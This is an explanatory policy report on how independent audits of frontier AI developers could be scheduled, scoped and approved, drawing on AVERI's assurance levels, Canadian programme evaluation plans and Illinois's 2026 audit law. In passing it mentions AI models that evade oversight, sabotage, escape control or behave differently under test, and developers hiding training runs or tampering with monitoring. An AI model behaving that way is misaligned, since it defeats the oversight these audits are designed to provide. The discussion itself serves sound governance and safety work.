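# Scheduling and Approving Independent External Audits of AI Developers

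## What an audit schedule is and why AI developers might need one

An audit schedule is a plan, made in advance, that lists which organisations or systems will be reviewed, how often, by whom, and who must consent to the arrangement. Governments have long scheduled audits of their own programmes this way. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, have usually arranged outside reviews one at a time and on terms they negotiated themselves, but Illinois has now ordered annual independent audits of the largest developers.

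Much of the information an outsider would need to judge an AI developer is private. A company may use models internally that it has never released. It holds the models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copied them could run a model without the company's safeguards. The company's managers also decide privately when a model is safe enough to sell. A reviewer can check these things only if the company cooperates or a rule compels it to.

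### Audits, evaluations and the people who do them

An audit is a structured check of an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Evaluation is a looser term that, in AI, means measuring or describing some property of a model, system or company, such as how often a model completes a hacking exercise. (In government, "programme evaluation" means studying whether a public programme is needed, works and is worth its cost.) Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's report of how much computing power it used in training. Auditors do both, but evaluations are not an audit unless someone has said beforehand what the results should show.

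An internal evaluator works for the organisation under review. The standard example is a developer's own safety team testing a new model for dangerous capabilities in the weeks before release. An external evaluator is outside the organisation, regardless of who chose or paid it. A clear example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models before and after release.

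Internal auditors know more about a developer's systems than external auditors do, but their findings are harder to believe. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of purpose from an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that internal auditors may go easy on a system because they don't want colleagues to see them as slowing everyone down. Apollo is an external auditor, so it has an interest in the argument, but there is also some evidence from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration gradually let Boeing certify more of its own work, up to 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, the airliner whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were meant to represent the regulator's interests inside the company. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported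 safety concerns. This is strong evidence that insiders were under pressure, though weaker evidence that outsiders would have caught the aircraft's fault.

### Five decisions

An entry in an audit schedule specifies what the audit covers, when it happens, who does it, who approves the arrangement and what happens to the results. In a hypothetical entry, audit firm Y audits every model that Developer X runs, inside or outside the company, each March and again after any serious incident. The state regulator must approve the arrangement. A full report is due to the board and the regulator by June, and a public summary is due by July.

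Coverage is probably harder than it sounds. In Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), an interview for the publication Lawfare, Miles Brundage argues that auditors should examine whole companies instead of single models. Brundage is a former OpenAI adviser who now runs a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). An auditor who examined only a company's public chatbot could correctly find it well controlled but miss an internal research model with far broader permissions.

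A schedule can set an audit for a particular date, tie it to an event, or do both. AVERI would have faster-changing things reviewed more often. A schedule may also name the audit firm in advance or specify only the qualifications it needs. One lead auditor may be responsible for a group of specialist subcontractors, since few organisations understand both bioweapons and data-centre security.

One party can propose an evaluator and a list of systems to audit, while another has the power to approve or refuse the proposal. If a developer drafts its own schedule and no other party can refuse it, the developer can leave out anything it doesn't want examined.

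Somebody has to decide who reads the audit report and what happens if its findings are bad. AVERI proposes sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company would also publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Publication alone may change little, and Apollo Research holds that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to make systems safer.

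### Reviews at the developer's invitation

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but at the start of 2026, reviews of frontier developers that drew on non-public information were overwhelmingly voluntary. The developer and the evaluator negotiated a confidential contract covering scope, access and the right to publish, and regulators and the public usually did not see the terms.

The power to set an audit's timing matters because the time available determines which tests are possible. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot system of tiered testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. Tests with substantial manual work take one to two weeks to run. The deepest tests, in which domain experts attack the model or researchers measure how much it helps people with a dangerous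 task, can take several weeks. Outside evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks before a launch, and often get only days. A developer that offers one week therefore rules out the deepest tests, whether or not it intends to.

Outside reviews of AI developers have concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave. Far fewer have looked at how developers make decisions, or at models they use only internally. Some of the reports that companies publish with new models mention outside testers without naming them. Evaluators also want to be invited back, which gives them a reason to soften their findings, though this doesn't prove that any of them have.

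A schedule stops the developer from choosing when it is audited and makes a missing review visible. A voluntary test that never happens is easy to overlook, but people can ask why an audit due in March didn't happen. If the schedule fixes only the date, the developer can still negotiate scope and publication, and so keeps most of its discretion. A fixed date also lets the developer tidy up before the auditors arrive. Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss what they call the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software recognised an emissions test.

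### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same date and scope can still differ greatly in how thoroughly the auditors investigate. In January 2026, AVERI proposed grading audits by how much confidence they can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AVERI has some stake in the idea. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), it calls itself a think tank with no plan to sign up big companies as audit customers, but its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, and insurers stand to gain from better information about AI risk.

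The levels depend heavily on access. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind its answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and everything else inside the model.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect |
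|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, plus its reasoning and output probabilities; a small amount of private documentation | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
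| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; internal safety documents, decision records and samples of logs; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major hidden training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself or collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
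| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records across the computing infrastructure and short-notice inspections of sites | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor trusts nearly everything the company states about itself. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. That is useful to know, but it provides very little information about the company. Some other professions would not call such a light engagement an audit. AVERI counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the first examples. METR reviewed Anthropic's own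 report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models.

At AAL-2 the auditors gather most of their own evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether the results hold, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and interview staff about how decisions get made in practice. They still assume that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

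At AAL-3, auditors no longer rely on much of that good faith. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and somebody other than the developer pays them. They also use compute accounting, comparing the computing power a company has with the uses it declares, so that a large secret training run would leave an unexplained gap. At AAL-4, auditors assume the developer will cheat if it can. The audits resemble arms-control inspections, with several independently selected teams, unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers and chips that produce signed evidence of their own configuration. AVERI has in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

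AVERI currently recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These could be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. In January 2026, AVERI considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. It considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. With significant early investment, it thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though it marked both dates as uncertain.

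A law or contract that calls for "an annual audit" doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be or how long its conclusions should hold. A yearly AAL-1 audit gives a few weeks of light scrutiny, and its conclusions can be out of date soon afterwards. At the upper two levels, the audit date matters less because auditing is nearly continuous.

### The case for and the case against

AI developers profit from releasing early and also judge whether release is safe, so their safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off too soon. An outside auditor with no stake in the launch has less reason to give in to that pressure, and one who works with several developers can compare them. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is some evidence that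 outside testing helps. Those tests were voluntary, so they support external review in general but don't show whether a fixed schedule improves it. The main argument for a common schedule is that careless companies couldn't opt out, provided somebody can enforce it. When audits are optional, careful companies take on the burden and careless ones can stay away, even though a serious accident at a careless company would damage trust in the whole industry.

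Cost is the simplest objection. AVERI's own loose estimates run from about $300,000 for a light engagement to several million dollars a year for the deepest. Box-ticking may be a worse problem, because developers who know the criteria can tune models and paperwork to meet them. Apollo Research calls this "overfitting to audits" and lists it among the limits of auditing. Existing rules also mostly require a developer to have a safety policy, with few requirements for its content, so a company with a weak policy could pass every year. Audits may also create false confidence. Much of the public believes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a poor record of catching deliberate deceit. AI auditors are in an even weaker position, as the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system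 as safe. That judgement is now well over a year old, but AVERI concedes in its more recent framework that auditors at its lowest level, AAL-1, could miss any intentional concealment. If a developer presented a yearly AAL-1 audit as proof of safety, the public could well end up worse informed than with no audit.

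## How governments schedule evaluations of their own programmes

Canada has had central rules for evaluating government programmes since 1977, and each large federal department now keeps a rolling five-year schedule called a Departmental Evaluation Plan. Every year the department removes the year that has ended, adds a new one at the end and revises the years in between. These evaluations cover different questions from an AI audit, but scheduling them involves the same choices.

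The current rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy on Results* (2023), in force since July 2016. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees spending and management across government, and the Secretariat is its staff. The official at the top of each department has the title of deputy head. Departments with budgets under $300 million a year don't have to write a formal plan. (All the Canadian sums here are in Canadian dollars.)

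### Listing the programmes

A department starts by dividing its work into a list of programmes. *Treasury Board Policy on Results* (Faragone, 2026), a presentation by a Secretariat official, explains that this list must account for all of the department's spending and staff, apart from internal services such as human resources. Auditors call a full list like this the audit universe, and nobody can schedule a review of something missing from it.

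Parks Canada's *Evaluation Plan 2019-2020 to 2023-2024* (2019) is a good plan to follow because the agency published its scoring rules along with its dates. Parks Canada runs 47 national parks and 171 national historic sites. Its official list had only five programmes, so its evaluators split them into 32 smaller entries, such as roads and visitor safety, mostly by following the agency's accounting codes.

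A department can more easily report full evaluation coverage if it divides its work into fewer programmes. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reorganised in 2024–25 and cut its list from 43 programmes to 8. Its *Five-Year Departmental Evaluation Plan 2025-26 to 2029-30* (2025) then reported planned coverage of "8 of 8". One of the eight includes all development, humanitarian, peace and security work and has a budget of about $5 billion a year, so the department could count it as covered without examining large parts of it. The department wanted its list to match its new structure, and there is no sign that it was trying to inflate its coverage figure.

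### Evaluations that must happen

Departments must schedule some evaluations regardless of priority. The *Federal Accountability Act* (2006) required them to review the relevance and effectiveness of every ongoing programme of grants or contributions, meaning payments to outside recipients, once every five years. Parliament let the Treasury Board make exceptions, and the Board has exempted programmes that spend an average of less than $5 million a year over five years. Departments must also schedule any evaluation that another law requires, that they promised when asking for funding, or that the Secretary of the Treasury Board has requested.

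Parks Canada had three programmes in this compulsory group. Its General Class Contribution Program averaged $5.0 million a year, right at the threshold. The agency had approved the last evaluation in March 2017, so the next was due by March 2022. The agency included a contribution to the Trans Canada Trail, which averaged $6.0 million a year, in the same evaluation. The law enforcement programme had the same deadline because an evaluation every five years was a condition of its funding. A cost-sharing programme for historic sites averaged $3.8 million, below the threshold. Its last evaluation dated from 2012, and the agency left it out of the new schedule.

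Such obligations can take up most of a plan. At Global Affairs Canada, the grants rule accounts for 31% of the planned work, and promises in funding proposals and Cabinet papers account for another 47%. Only 16% reflects the department's own priorities.

### How a rating becomes a date

Everything else on the list competes for the evaluators' remaining time. Parks Canada scored entries 4, 2 or 0 on each of nine dimensions. For size, an activity scored 4 if it took more than 10% of the agency's spending, 2 for between 5% and 10%, and 0 for anything less. The other eight dimensions were:

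- commitments to the Treasury Board
- links to government priorities
- known problems
- the number of people the activity reaches
- complexity
- risk to health and safety
- risk to the environment and cultural heritage
- political and public sensitivity

The two risk scores measure how bad a failure would be, ignoring the agency's precautions. Managers therefore can't lower them by arguing that they have the danger under control. They can more easily influence the score for known problems, because it depends partly on what they tell the evaluators. The agency's table shows only an overall rating of high, medium or low for each entry, so an outsider can't check how the evaluators arrived at it.

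Parks Canada gave its heritage canals a high rating. Running them involves dams, bridges and flood control, and the scoring rules list dam safety as an example of a serious hazard. An evaluation would need about 2,500 hours. The evaluation unit had roughly 6,300 hours a year and estimated that, without hiring contractors, it could run at most two evaluations of that size at once. It also had two compulsory evaluations to deliver by March 2022 and five earlier projects to finish. The canals evaluation was scheduled to start in November 2020 and finish in December 2021, more than two years after the agency approved the plan.

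Parks Canada rated only four entries high, and their dates vary a great deal. One low-rated entry went ahead of most of them.

| Activity | Rating | Start | Expected approval | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | High | November 2017 | May 2020 | Already under way; the agency widened its scope in autumn 2018 |
| Heritage canals | High | November 2020 | December 2021 | About 2,500 hours of work |
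| Indigenous engagement and reconciliation | High | January 2022 | June 2023 | About 3,000 hours, with the largest operating budget in the schedule |
| Upkeep of buildings and other assets | High | None | None | Left out because other evaluations, including roads and canals, would partly cover it |
| Learn-to-Camp, a programme for new campers | Low | January 2020 | December 2020 | About 1,000 hours; the minister had a commitment to expand the programme |

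Parks Canada's evaluators could schedule an evaluation because of a programme's rating, because the programme needed one, or because of a particular risk. That is reasonable, since a small evaluation can fill a gap that a big one can't. It also gives whoever draws up the calendar a good deal of discretion beyond the ratings.

The calendar also had more than two substantial evaluations running at once in 16 of its 20 quarters, although the unit estimated that it could handle no more than two. The unit had six posts but expected the equivalent of only about 4.5 full-time staff that year. All five of the agency's unfinished evaluations had already been delayed by 5 to 22 months. The chief executive approved the plan in October 2019, more than six months into the first year it covered. Departments with more staff can do better. Global Affairs Canada, with 49 posts in its evaluation function,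 finished all seven of the evaluations it had planned for 2024–25.

### What the schedule leaves out

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Results* (2016) also requires each department to list the programmes it won't evaluate in the next five years. For each one, the department must give its main reasons and the year of the last evaluation.

The list of programmes that won't be evaluated may be the most useful page in a plan for an outsider. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Departmental Evaluation Plan* (2025) excludes seven programme areas that make up 14.39% of the department's planned programme spending. Three-quarters of that is for work on Parliament Hill and its surroundings, which the department last evaluated in 2012–13. The plan gives reasons for the exclusions, including a previous full evaluation, frequent attention from other oversight bodies, low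 spending and a stable design. An outsider who thinks the 2012–13 evaluation is too old can use this information to object.

Being on the schedule doesn't guarantee an evaluation either. The same department has never evaluated its procurement programme or its administration of federal pay. It plans to start evaluating procurement in late 2028 and pay administration in spring 2029. It describes only the first year of the plan as its strongest commitment, and it may add, delete or change projects in each yearly update, so an evaluation listed for the fifth year may not happen as planned.

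### Who approves the plan

The deputy head approves the plan every year and sends it to the Secretariat. The Secretariat advises the department during drafting, but the policy gives it no power to reject the plan. In practice, the department's head of evaluation writes the plan, a committee of senior officials reviews it, and the deputy head signs a note whose wording the Treasury Board has fixed. The note confirms that the plan covers the compulsory grant programmes and follows the required procedures.

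Only a few people reviewed and approved Parks Canada's evaluation plan. The review committee consisted of the agency's top managers and was chaired by the chief executive. It recommended the plan in September 2019, and three weeks later the chief executive, who was also responsible for all of the programmes on the list, approved it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat follows the same practice for its own programmes, and its Secretary approved its *Evaluation engagements planned for fiscal year 2025-2026 to fiscal year 2029-2030*.

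The Secretariat's main powers belong to its Secretary, who approves a department's first list of programmes, can order a specific evaluation that the department didn't plan, and can launch centrally run evaluations. The department pays for any evaluation the Secretary orders. But a department can later change its list, as Global Affairs Canada did, and only has to inform the Secretariat.

The department's own staff also do most of the evaluating, sometimes with help from consultants. Canada has some protections against the bias this can cause. The head of evaluation has direct access to the deputy head, and draft reports go to the deputy head and the committee at the same time, so neither can edit a draft before the other sees it. Departments must publish the final reports along with the managers' responses. Large departments must also arrange a "neutral assessment" of their evaluation units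 every five years. Parks Canada hired a consultant for its 2017 assessment.

### Full coverage and selective coverage

Canada tried for several years to evaluate all direct programme spending. In autumn 2009 its Auditor General reported that six departments had been evaluating programmes worth only 5% to 13% of their programme spending each year. At that pace they would have needed between 8 and 20 years to cover it all. A new policy that year required departments to evaluate all direct programme spending every five years and to answer five compulsory questions about relevance and performance. Departments had four years to build capacity, during which they could choose what to evaluate according to risk.

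A report by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that departments evaluated more of their spending than before 2009 and mostly met the separate duty to review grants. Spending on evaluation rose at first, then fluctuated and declined, so departments were trying to evaluate more without a lasting increase in resources. The foreign ministry's 2014 plan, which the online library BetterEvaluation describes, aimed for "100% evaluation coverage" of development grants and direct programme spending.

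The best official evidence on the policy is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Evaluation of the 2009 Policy on Evaluation*, carried out in 2013–14. The Secretariat was evaluating its own policy, although outside consultants assessed the policy's performance. Using surveys, case studies, interviews and monitoring data, the evaluation found that officials used evaluations widely, mainly to improve policies and programmes, and that some programmes benefited from being evaluated for the first time. Departments had also become more willing to use evidence over the same period, so these results can't all be attributed to the coverage rule.

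Full coverage also had drawbacks. Departments saved money by evaluating several programmes together, but some managers then learned less about their own programme than they had from the individual evaluations done before 2009. Evaluation units busy meeting the five-year deadline struggled to respond to urgent requests from senior officials. Some individual evaluations were of little use to anyone. The team identified the fixed five-year frequency as the central difficulty in most departments, and suggested that some programmes needed evaluating less often and others more often. Evaluators also lacked good performance and financial data, which no change to the schedule could have fixed.

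The team recommended more flexibility, and the 2016 policy provided it. Departments must still evaluate larger grant programmes every five years, but they should evaluate everything else "periodically", at times they choose according to risk and need. Departments had expected to meet the first deadline for full coverage, in 2018, but Canada dropped the requirement before then.

There is little evidence that selective coverage has given evaluators more time for the most important questions, as it should have. *Putting Programs to the Test* (Lester and Robidoux, 2026), a report for the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank, describes Lester's earlier review of 48 evaluations that eight departments produced between 2020 and 2024. Only four considered whether a programme gave taxpayers value for money, although about 70% of the programmes had economic goals clear enough to make this possible. Lester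 and Robidoux blame loose requirements, missing data and a reluctance to draw attention to programmes that perform badly. Value for money is hard to assess, and an evaluation can improve a programme without assessing it, but four of 48 is too few for a system meant to guide spending.

Faragone said in January 2026 that the government planned to relax the requirements further by reducing the number of compulsory grant evaluations and abolishing the five-yearly neutral assessments, partly to save money. Lester and Robidoux also favour fewer compulsory evaluations. They would raise the threshold from $5 million to between $10 million and $15 million, and relax the five-year cycle where a good evaluation already exists and the programme hasn't materially changed. But they would also set stricter requirements for what an evaluation must contain and create an independent "evaluator general" to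 help departments and carry out some of the work. In August 2026 they still described the 2016 policy as the foundation of the system.

### South Africa, the European Union and the United States

Under South Africa's National Evaluation Policy Framework of 2011, departments propose evaluations, the government's central monitoring department helps to select them, and Cabinet approves the resulting National Evaluation Plan. The plan covers only selected programmes of national importance. The early plans ran for three years and rolled forward annually, while a later one covers 2020 to 2025. Outside contractors usually carry out the evaluations, under a steering committee that includes the department whose programme they are evaluating.

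The European Union's cohesion funds pay for development in its poorer regions. A national or regional "managing authority" runs each programme and drafts its evaluation plan. Under Article 44 of the EU's Common Provisions Regulation of 2021, the authority has one year from the programme's approval to submit the plan to a monitoring committee. The committee includes public bodies, business and union representatives, and civil society groups, and Article 40 gives it the power to approve the plan and any amendments. The evaluators can come from inside or outside the authority, but they must be "functionally independent", which in practice means they don't answer to the people running the programme. Although the plan can be amended, every programme must have an evaluation of its impact by 30 June 2029.

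In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) requires the head of each of the largest federal agencies to issue an evaluation plan every year. The plan sets out the main questions for each "significant" evaluation the agency intends to begin in the next fiscal year, and it draws on a longer list of research questions in the agency's four-year strategic plan. The Act doesn't require any outside body to approve the evaluation plan, and agencies have considerable freedom to decide which evaluations count as significant.

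| | Cycle | Who approves | Who evaluates | Evaluators named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Five years, updated yearly | The department's own deputy head; the Secretariat receives the plan | Mostly the department's own evaluators, sometimes with consultants | Not required; joint evaluations name a lead department |
| South Africa | Three years, updated yearly, in the early plans; five years in the plan for 2020–2025 | Cabinet | Usually outside contractors | Not required |
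| EU cohesion funds | One plan per funding period, open to amendment | A monitoring committee | Internal or external experts who are functionally independent | Not required |
| United States | Yearly, tied to a four-year strategic plan | The agency's own head issues it | Agency staff or contractors | Not required |

None of the four requires an organisation to name its evaluators when it submits the schedule, so a government that wanted to approve an AI developer's auditor and audit dates together would have to look elsewhere for a precedent. Only South Africa and the EU require consent from a body other than the organisation under review.

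### What would carry over to AI developers

The most obvious difference between government programmes and AI developers is how quickly they change. Parks Canada allowed up to 18 months for a medium-sized evaluation, and Global Affairs Canada's evaluations often take 12 to 18 months. A canal changes little in that time, but an AI developer can change a model within weeks. Global Affairs Canada is trying out narrower reviews that take four to six months, but even those could finish after the model under review had gone out of use. A five-year calendar might suit matters that change slowly, such as how a company's board oversees safety, but it would be nearly useless for individual models.

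Departments also delay evaluations when they expect a programme to change. Parks Canada left several activities out of its schedule partly because it expected them to change substantially soon. This makes sense when the changes will eventually stop, since a report written just before them would soon be out of date. But an AI developer would always have another change coming, so the same reasoning could postpone an audit forever. A schedule for AI audits would have to bring a review forward when something important changed.

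The other big difference is that Canadian departments depend on the Treasury Board for funding and have to support their requests with evaluation evidence. Nearly half of the planned work at Global Affairs Canada exists because of promises made in funding proposals and Cabinet papers. A private developer gets its money from investors and customers, so a government would need some other hold over it, such as a legal duty or a condition in a public contract. Canada's approval arrangements also work less well without that dependence. As a public official, a deputy head who approves a weak plan must answer the Secretariat's requests for information and may have to ask the Treasury Board for money the next year, whereas a chief executive who approved the company's own audit schedule would face neither pressure. The EU's monitoring committee is probably a better model, provided that the company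 doesn't choose the members.

Several of the Canadian features don't depend on speed or funding. One is a complete list of activities, drawn up before anyone decides what to review. Such a list would be at least as valuable at an AI developer, where outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. The developer should need consent both to create the list and to change it. Otherwise it could merge a dozen systems into one entry and report full coverage after an audit of only the safest one.

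Developers could also adopt the list of exclusions, stating which systems no auditor will examine, why, and when each was last examined. Some of this would have to stay confidential, but a regulator could see the full version, and Canada already lets departments protect classified information when they publish evaluation reports. Parks Canada's way of scoring risk is also worth copying. A model that could help someone build a weapon would get a high score for that capability, however confident the developer was in its safeguards. Auditors would then test those safeguards instead of skipping the model because the developer had vouched for them.

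Canada's experience with full coverage is harder to apply, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could plausibly audit all of them every year, and none would go a decade without scrutiny. Auditors would still have to choose which systems to examine closely within each company. If they tried to examine every system to the same depth, they would probably group systems together and learn little about each, as Canadian evaluators did after 2009.

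An AI audit programme should also keep some auditors free for work that arises after the schedule is set. Parks Canada scheduled more work than it estimated its staff could handle, which left little room for anything unexpected. The Secretary can order an extra evaluation at the department's expense. A regulator with the same power could send the free auditors to examine a model that appeared after the developer had filed its schedule, at the developer's expense.

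## What AI developers are already required or have promised to do

Illinois requires annual audits of the largest AI developers under Senate Bill 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law doesn't let state regulators order an extra audit or choose the auditor. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois went further by making developers hire an outside auditor. Developers have also promised outside checks in two voluntary documents, a European code of practice and a one-page accord with the White House.

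The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a log of the bill's progress, lists four Senate amendments and none from the House, so the governor received the wording that the Senate had approved.

### When the Illinois audits start

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor annually from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model above a set amount of computing power and its group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. For example, a company with such a model whose group revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would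 qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April 2029.

The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but does not specify when the auditor must finish or which months the audit should cover. A developer that hired its auditor in January 2028 might publish a report that autumn. Another could argue that hiring one in December 2028 was enough for that year, in which case the public would not see a report until 2029.

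The first audits may also have little to examine, because the duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. An auditor who started work in January 2028 could check the framework's wording but would have almost no record of whether the company followed it. Developers that already publish frameworks under California's law will have a longer record, but the Illinois auditor's job is to check compliance with the Illinois duties.

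### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, Section 10. The auditor has to establish whether the developer has:

- published, implemented and followed a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks
- reviewed that framework at least once a year, and published its reasons within 30 days of any material change
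- published a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved
- sent the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about its own compliance

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

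The audit covers internal deployment, which makes the Act broader than most voluntary testing. The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The state's emergency management agency has some say over written updates but no stated power to reject that schedule, so the developer could choose a slower one and defend it as reasonable.

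Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and they must not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. These duties are in other sections of the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor could find problems when checking this. But an auditor could complete everything the Act requires without comparing the company's internal incident log with the reports it sent to the state.

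The auditor mainly determines whether the developer "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe or whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. The audit is more useful when a developer publishes an ambitious framework and then ignores it, because the Act makes those promises binding and has an outsider check them.

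### How deep the audit goes

The General Assembly didn't specify how long the audit should last or how much testing it should include. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing. Professional bodies have developed standards for financial audits over decades, but frontier AI has no comparable set. A developer and its auditor could therefore agree on something close to AAL-1, the lightest level on AVERI's scale. To check properly whether a company follows its framework in practice, an auditor needs the interviews and internal records of an AAL-2 audit. The Act doesn't explicitly require these, though an auditor who skipped them would have trouble defending a finding of substantial compliance.

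The rules on access are also open to dispute. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The clause doesn't mention running the models, inspecting their weights or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that some of this is necessary, but the Act has no procedure for settling the dispute if the developer disagrees. The auditor could then only resign or describe the restriction in the report, which must cover the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed.

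Developers may also impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring the work to be done on the developer's premises and restricting notes or copies. Some restrictions make sense, because stolen model weights or details of a weapons test could do real harm. But auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached a conclusion, and an auditor who leaves without notes has little for others to check.

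### Who chooses and approves the auditor

The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The state doesn't license auditors or keep a list of acceptable firms, and developers don't have to submit the auditor's name before the work begins.

The Act sets conditions that the developer must apply for itself, instead of requiring auditors to be approved. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. This wording would let an accounting firm lead the audit and hire AI specialists for the technical parts. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays cannot depend on the results.

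These rules bar an auditor from owning shares in the developer or receiving a bonus for a clean report. It is less clear whether they bar a firm that also sells the developer consulting work, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". A firm can audit the same developer indefinitely, and a developer unhappy with one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year.

The state and the public can examine the choice of auditor only after the audit. The auditor's report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and the firm's procedures for managing them. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement on a form designed by the state's emergency management agency. The agency could perhaps learn the auditor's name sooner by adding a question to that form, but it would have no power to reject the auditor.

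### Who sees the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer writes the summary, and the auditor doesn't have to confirm that it is fair, although AVERI would require that confirmation. Readers can compare the summary with the redacted report, so a misleading summary would be risky for the developer unless the redactions hid the passages that contradict it.

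The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It makes these decisions itself, and no arbitrator reviews them.

The state has no clear right to the unredacted report. A separate clause lets the agency and the Attorney General request access to the report, but specifies that they receive it "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" either office from freedom of information requests. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that the state might hold one, but didn't create a way to get it. A developer could volunteer a copy, and the Attorney General could presumably seek one in a lawsuit against the developer. Normally, though, officials receive the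 same redacted report as the public.

The developer must keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. This preserves evidence for a later investigation, and an executive who reads a bad finding will know that a court might also read it.

### Penalties

A developer that fails to have the audit done, doesn't publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also less than AVERI's cost estimate for the deepest audits, so a first fine alone would cost a developer less than such an audit. Bad publicity and the larger penalty for a repeat violation may matter more.

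A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The report can still expose the company to a fine if it shows that the company departed from its own framework, which is itself a violation. Because the report is useful evidence for the Attorney General, developers have a reason to prefer auditors who write cautiously and to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

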